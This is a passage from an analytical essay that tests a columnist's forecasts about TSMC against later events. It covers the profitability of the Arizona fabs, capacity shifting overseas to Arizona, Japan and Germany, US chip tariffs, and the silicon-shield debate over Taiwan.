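Culpan argued that Arizona would lose money, citing TSMC's own guidance that its overseas fabs would lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points. That is roughly $2.5 billion a year on revenue of about $95 billion. Sunny Lin, a UBS analyst, had calculated that the overseas fabs might have a gross margin close to zero. At that margin, they would almost certainly make an operating loss, because their gross profit wouldn't cover their other expenses.

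He thought the losses would last because of the timetable. A new fab starts out with thin or negative margins and becomes more profitable as its equipment depreciates. But TSMC planned to ramp up new Arizona fabs in 2025, 2028 and 2030, so each new one would start losing money around the time the previous one became profitable. He acknowledged in a footnote that the first fab might be profitable by about 2030, but said it would no longer be leading edge by then.

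The part about regulators is Culpan's conjecture. He writes that this is what TSMC "may be doing" and cites no source inside the company. Ordinary start-up costs would explain early losses just as well. Losses would also be an odd defence, because a dominant company that sells below cost can be accused of driving out rivals, and Intel was trying to win foundry customers in the same country. It is also unclear why a regulator would look at Arizona alone and ignore the profits in Taiwan.

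### What Arizona has earned

Zuhair's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle* describes four rough years up to the end of 2024. Borecraft puts the losses at $1.25 billion. TSMC Arizona then made a profit in the first quarter after Culpan's essay.

TSMC Arizona's profit was about NT$0.5 billion at first and rose to NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025. In the third quarter it fell 99%, to NT$41 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025).

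Some commentators blamed rising costs, but Culpan gave another explanation in Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*. His sources told him that a power fault at Linde's plant in mid-September had cut off the fab's gas supply and stopped production for at least a few hours. TSMC had to scrap thousands of wafers, and it was too late in the quarter to make up for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*, TSMC confirmed that a supplier had lost power but did not confirm that TSMC had lost any wafers.

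The outage probably explains only part of the fall. Profit dropped by about $139 million, whereas Patel and colleagues describe the scrapped wafers only as a "multi-million dollar" loss. Culpan compares the outage with a batch of bad chemicals in 2019 that ruined a large number of wafers and cost TSMC around $25 million in operating profit over the year. He also mentions depreciation on equipment that wasn't yet generating revenue, and says the outage might have reduced earnings only slightly. He was right that one bad quarter didn't show that the fab was failing.

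TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026) reports that the Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$36.1 billion (about $1.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as it had lost in four years. It overtook TSMC's fab in Nanjing, China, as the company's most profitable overseas subsidiary. Second-quarter profit was 8% lower than the first quarter's, and analysts expect depreciation to put more pressure on profit as TSMC builds more fabs.

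The fairest conclusion is that Culpan was wrong about the first fab, despite his footnote. He expected it to lose money for a few years, but it did so for only a few months. His forecast was for "leading-edge US capacity", which on a strict reading excludes the first fab because N4 is now two generations behind N2. But N3 will also be behind N2 when it reaches Arizona in 2027, so on that reading TSMC may never have any leading-edge capacity there. His subtitle was also broader, saying that America's most advanced fabs would "remain underwater into the 2030s". The second fab will be a better test of his idea that each new fab wipes out the profits of the last.

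He read too much into the margin guidance. A fab can lower TSMC's average margin and still earn a good profit, because the average is so high. Suppose the overseas fabs bring in 5% of revenue (an invented figure) and the Taiwanese fabs have a gross margin of 68%. If the overseas fabs earn a margin of 30%, they lower the company's average by 5% of the 38-point gap, or 1.9 points. In 2024, when TSMC's margin was about 55%, fabs of that relative size would have had to earn no gross profit at all to lower the average by nearly three points, as Lin calculated. TSMC's margins have since risen so much that fabs can cause a similar drag and still earn a healthy profit.

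The drag has been at or below the low end of TSMC's guidance. TSMC cut its estimate for 2025 to between one and two points, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Huang put the drag at about two points for 2026, which he credited partly to TSMC's larger scale and lower costs. Two points of this year's revenue is about $3.5 billion, more than the $2.5 billion Culpan expected. Huang expects the drag to widen to three or four points in the coming years as more American fabs start up, which would be $5–7 billion even if revenue stopped growing.

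Arizona's profit of more than a billion dollars in half a year also largely refutes the theory that TSMC wanted the factories to lose a little money so that it would look less like a monopoly. TSMC's company-wide gross margin, which Culpan saw as awkward in 2024, has meanwhile risen from about 55% to 66%.

### SemiAnalysis on the overseas fabs

Patel and colleagues view Arizona more favourably than Culpan's essay did, at least for its manufacturing. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona, Rick Cassidy, said its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. A month earlier, Culpan's sources had said the yield was slightly below Taiwan's and expected it to catch up within months.

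Patel and colleagues call the result a positive signal but don't think it shows that Arizona is better. TSMC had spent more than two years perfecting N4 in Taiwan before moving it. Arizona began with small chips of about 100 square millimetres, while the fabs in Tainan were making Nvidia processors of nearly 800. A flaw ruins the whole chip it falls on, so each one wastes much more of the wafer when the chips are large. By July 2026 the City of Phoenix described the yields as equal, which is still a good result for a new site.

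They are less positive about cost, and write that particular items make the Arizona fab "many times more expensive" than Taiwanese ones. This is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' 10% figure unless they mainly mean construction costs.

They also explain why so many people expected Arizona to go wrong. In 1996 TSMC set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington state, with three of its customers. Almost everything cost more than planned, and operations took four years to settle down. Even then, profit margins on the same products were 20–25% lower than in Taiwan. Morris Chang later called it a dream that had become a nightmare, and he dismissed the American push to make more chips at home as "a very expensive exercise in futility". Culpan cited Chang's doubts about American manufacturing talent in his 2022 column. The pessimism was reasonable given WaferTech, but Arizona has done far better.

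SemiAnalysis and Culpan agree most on suppliers. TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, says that in Taiwan's science parks the company can get anything it needs within an hour. In Arizona it still relies largely on materials and engineers from Asia, and Patel and colleagues expect this to limit how far the site can grow until more suppliers move there. One fab can run on parts and people flown in from Taiwan, but supplying six or more this way will be much harder.

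## Does he think building abroad weakens Taiwan or TSMC?

Culpan thinks building abroad does little harm to Taiwan or TSMC, because the engineers who develop new nodes will stay in Taiwan and so will most of the fabs. He is probably right about the engineers. His capacity figures are reasonable for TSMC as a whole, but they don't show how much of its newest technology is going to Arizona.

### The chefs stay in Taiwan

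In the 2024 interview on Metacast, Culpan compares the engineers who develop a new process to a head chef, and the operations teams to the staff who cook the dish every day. He expected more of the production to move to Arizona, up to "maybe five or six percent" of TSMC's capacity. He thought the engineers who develop new processes would stay in Taiwan because they build on generations of knowledge that TSMC can't easily move.

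TSMC's American plans had grown a lot by June 2026, but his view hadn't changed. He told Ghost Island Media that the US would have a "low to mid single digit" percentage of capacity even after TSMC built every announced and rumoured fab. Taiwan would keep about 90%. He said more than half of TSMC's roughly 90,000 employees have an advanced degree, and their suppliers are in Taiwan too. He expects Arizona to catch up somewhat but never fully, because engineers who have just worked out a new node will take it to the nearest fabs first.

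The website Live in the Future projects that TSMC's Arizona plants will make about 100,000 wafers a month once the company finishes building there. That is 1.2 million a year, or 5.7% of the 21 million wafers Culpan once projected for the whole company in 2026. So his estimate of 5–6% is fair if you count every node.

But the same site puts Taiwan's capacity for N3 and N2 alone at a little over 240,000 wafers a month. If Arizona's 100,000 are all advanced wafers too, they would make up nearly 30% of the combined total for Taiwan and Arizona. This is close to the City of Phoenix's forecast for 2 nanometres and below, and to guidance that Live in the Future attributes to TSMC. Arizona would therefore have 6% of TSMC's capacity if you include the old nodes, but about 30% if you don't, which is the more useful figure for AI chips.

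Culpan's 90% for Taiwan also looks high. In January 2023, TSMC said that about 20% of its capacity at 28 nanometres and below would be overseas in about five years, according to an August 2023 editorial in the Taipei Times. TSMC has announced most of its American fabs since then.

His claim about research is stronger, because the research centre planned for Arizona could just improve the nodes already running in Phoenix rather than develop new ones.

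### What a war would do to Arizona

Culpan made the same argument about a war in a 2022 TechCentral column. If China attacked Taiwan, he wrote, TSMC's research, planning and central operations there would stop, at least for a while. Its Arizona site would then lose the know-how it needs, and a war 11,000 kilometres away would soon threaten thousands of American jobs.

This is convincing for new nodes, but his own kitchen comparison suggests that the old ones would decline more slowly. The staff in Phoenix already know how to make N4 chips and could go on making them as long as they could get spare parts and chemicals. That would be hard, because so many of Arizona's supplies come from Asia. A fab stuck on N4 for years would fall far behind, but the US would still be very glad to have it in a war.

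Culpan now puts more weight on what happens after a wafer leaves the fab. Someone has to package the chips, mount them on modules and circuit boards, and build the boards into servers. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do most of this work. So he argues that the US would still need Taiwan even if TSMC moved every fab to Arizona.

He was less sure in 2024, when he thought North America was "very very close" to independence in making AI servers, because Amkor would package chips in Arizona and factories in Mexico could do the next steps. In 2026 he said those later steps would stay in Asia, though earlier in the same interview he mentioned Foxconn's statement that it makes more AI servers in the US than anywhere else. Foxconn is Taiwanese, so the US still depends on a Taiwanese company, but a war in Taiwan wouldn't destroy a server factory in Texas. Packaging supports his view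 better, because wafers made in Arizona still have to fly to Taiwan to be packaged.

### Japan and Germany

Culpan doesn't think TSMC ever wanted to expand in Arizona, or was very excited about Germany. In his account, American politicians pressured Apple, Nvidia and AMD, which then pressured TSMC so that they could advertise American-made chips. TSMC was more willing to build in Japan because it is a short flight away, in nearly the same time zone and culturally similar.

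In 2024 he described the Japanese and German plants as making chips for cars and industrial electronics, not for AI servers or iPhones. That was accurate then, and it still fits the plans for Germany but no longer fits those for Japan.

TSMC's partners in its Kumamoto venture in Japan include Sony and the car-parts maker Denso. TSMC announced it in 2021 as a $7 billion project to make 45,000 wafers a month at 22 and 28 nanometres. Modern Diplomacy's *From TSMC’s Overseas Factory Profits and Losses, Assessing Opportunities in Europe* (2025) reports that the first fab began mass production in late 2024 and that the venture had lost about $248 million over three years.

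In February 2026 TSMC told Culpan that its second Kumamoto fab, then under construction, would make 3-nanometre chips "to meet strong demand driven by AI", instead of using 6- and 7-nanometre technology as previously planned. He reported the change in Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy*. The new plan could add 50,000 wafers a month, about twice what his sources expected from the first Arizona fab once it was finished.

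He gives two practical reasons for the switch to N3. TSMC is short of land and time for new leading-edge fabs, and it had already planned to install extreme ultraviolet machines in Kumamoto, so moving up to N3 wasn't a very big step. His sources also said that demand for car and specialty chips was weaker than expected, and he thinks N3 will help to use the spare capacity. But N3 orders can't fill the older machines in the first fab, so the switch only keeps TSMC from adding even more capacity for a weak market.

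Culpan says the finished wafers will probably be flown to Taiwan for packaging, so the new fab does little to make Japan independent. But it makes his description of the overseas plants out of date, because TSMC is now putting AI chip production in Japan for its own reasons as well as political ones.

In Dresden, TSMC owns 70% of a joint venture in which Bosch, Infineon and NXP have 10% each. The Taipei Times reported in 2023 that the fab would make 40,000 wafers a month with 28/22- and 16/12-nanometre technology. When TSMC broke ground in August 2024, Fortune put the cost at €10 billion, about half of it from state subsidies. A 2025 ISDP policy brief still describes the plant as making mature chips for cars and industry. Even at full output, the plant would hardly affect Taiwan's share of advanced chips.

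### The tariff essay

In early 2025 President Trump threatened to put a tariff of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips. Culpan's February essay in Culpium, the one in which he also attacked Stargate, argues that this "TSMC Tax" would mostly hurt Americans. He went through US trade data for 2024 and found $56 billion of relevant imports from Taiwan:

| Category | Imports from Taiwan, 2024 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
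| Stand-alone chips | $10 billion | Intel and AMD processors |
| Modules and subsystems, including graphics processors | $22.6 billion | Boards carrying several chips |
| Fully or partly assembled systems | $23.6 billion | Nvidia's DGX A100 |

The categories matter because customs officers apply tariffs by product code. Nvidia usually sells its AI processors on modules, so a tariff on bare chips would largely miss them. It would hit Intel and AMD instead. Culpan's example is an Intel processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and Intel sells for $256. A 100% duty would raise the price to $512 if Intel passed it all on. Some AMD server processors would cost more than $20,000.

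These are upper limits, since importers pay duty on the declared value of a shipment, which can be lower than the list price. Whatever the exact price, his main point is that TSMC's customers can't get equivalent chips elsewhere, so they or their own customers would have to pay the duty.

A wider tariff would cover the AI hardware, but Culpan thought it would give Trump little extra leverage over TSMC, because companies further down the supply chain add most of the extra value in a module or server. It could also backfire, because American assemblers that had to pay a 100% tariff on their components might do the final assembly in Taiwan, Mexico or Vietnam.

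Culpan accepts that tariffs sometimes work. India used them to get companies to assemble more electronics there, but it already had workers, factories and several manufacturers to choose from. He says the US has only TSMC for leading-edge chips.

### What the US did instead

The US introduced a 25% chip tariff in January 2026, with large exceptions. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that it covers only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. Importers don't pay it on products for American data centres, or for six other uses, including research and consumer electronics.

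The data-centre exemption covers most of what Culpan was worried about. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers brought in processing units worth $143.2 billion between January and June 2026 and paid almost none of the tariff on them. At the full 25%, they would have owed about $36 billion. Officials avoided the outcome Culpan had warned about, though the exemption doesn't prove that they accepted his reasoning.

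The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to report on it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. This supports Culpan's view of who would pay, though a tech lobby has an interest in a high number. In September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that companies producing in the US would be exempt from wider chip tariffs and that others should expect to pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

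A US-Taiwan trade deal, also from January, covered tariffs more broadly. The Council on Foreign Relations summarises the main terms: the US would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the US, and Taiwan would guarantee another $250 billion in credit for them. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026), citing a US government fact sheet, calls the investments "new", but Stratfor's *U.S., Taiwan* (2026) says the investments include $100 billion TSMC had already pledged.

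The tariffs that included the 15% rate soon lost their legal basis, and in July the US put a 10% rate on Taiwan under a different law, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). In November the US proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including Taiwan, according to Stan's *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (2026).

### His forecasts about TSMC's response

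Culpan thought Trump really wanted TSMC to "kiss the ring" and promise more American investment. TSMC pledged another $100 billion the next month. In June 2026, his sources told him that Wei would make another big pledge within a few months, taking the total above $200 billion. The total reached $265 billion in July, and the US Commerce Department credits the January trade deal for the increase.

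Culpan joked that TSMC should keep its pledge vague and not worry much about following through. More seriously, he suggested that it could bring N3 to Arizona earlier than the planned 2028, then quietly drop N2 there and go straight to A16. He wasn't firmly predicting either move. N3 is now due in 2027, so the first seems to be happening. It's unclear whether TSMC will skip N2, because TSMC refers in its guidance to "2-nanometer-class and more advanced" production in the US, which could mean N2, A16 or both.

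Culpan thought US pressure would probably make TSMC spin off its Arizona business. TSMC would own all of the new company at first, then list it in New York and gradually reduce its stake. The company would license TSMC's technology, because Culpan saw "no hope" of it doing its own leading-edge research. He had first called the spin-off a long-term prospect, but Trump's threat made him wonder whether it would come sooner.

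TSMC Arizona was still a subsidiary in 2026, and the US government has so far used its leverage to get bigger pledges instead of a change of ownership. Arizona's profits would make it easier to sell shares in the business, but they also give TSMC more reason to keep it.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan worry about building abroad because of the "silicon shield", an idea that *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) traces to the journalist Craig Addison. Domino Theory divides it into two claims: that China won't invade because it might lose its own supply of chips, and that it also fears the US and others would step in to protect theirs. The second claim gets weaker if the US can make its own advanced chips.

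American officials have given Taiwan some reason to worry. In September 2025 Lutnick said that Taiwan should move half of its chipmaking capacity to the US. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her negotiators had never agreed to a 50-50 split, "nor would we agree to such conditions", according to Asia Times. Under the January deal, the US still aims to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the US, according to eWeek's *US, Taiwan Sign $250B AI Chip Deal*.

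Culpan doesn't seem to have said directly whether he believes in the silicon shield, so readers have to infer his view from his other arguments. He comes closest in the 2024 interview, where he says that "if Taiwan falls the US is in trouble" and that the damage to the world economy would make Covid look like a small sneeze. That gives the US a motive to protect Taiwan, but he acknowledges that defending another country is a big step, and he doesn't predict that the US would do it or that the prospect would deter China. If Taiwan keeps the research, most of the fabs and the later steps, as he expects, building abroad shouldn't reduce that motive much.

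The economist Liu Pei-chen expects a bigger change. In a news report reposted by Nenni (2026) in *More TSMC investment in US would mean dual production hubs*, Liu says that more investment in Arizona would probably give TSMC two production hubs, with American capacity nearly sufficient for local demand. That estimate seems too high if "local demand" means everything American companies buy. Those companies accounted for 64% of TSMC's revenue in 2021. If they buy a similar share of its most advanced chips, the 30% planned for Arizona would cover slightly less than half of their needs. That is still far more than Culpan's single digits suggest, and it might be enough to keep the most important American customers operating in a crisis.

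Others doubt that the shield exists. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman in 2023, said that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade Taiwan nor stop it from invading. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth, since the US has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, long before the island made important chips. That shows the US has other reasons to care about Taiwan, though chips could still add to them. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) suggests that closer cooperation on chips could strengthen the shield by giving the US a greater interest in Taiwan's security.

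Culpan gives good reasons to doubt a common assumption in this debate, that a fab in Arizona or Kumamoto is one Taiwan has lost. TSMC is still building in Taiwan, but he describes it as "rushing around the island" for a few spare hectares, and Taiwan is also short of workers. Electricity may be the tightest limit. According to Ghost Island Media, TSMC uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity and could use 24% by 2030, while the island imports almost 98% of its energy. Culpan says Taiwan can't keep growing as a maker of AI hardware unless it fixes its power supply. If it doesn't, TSMC could not have built some of its overseas fabs in Taiwan anyway.
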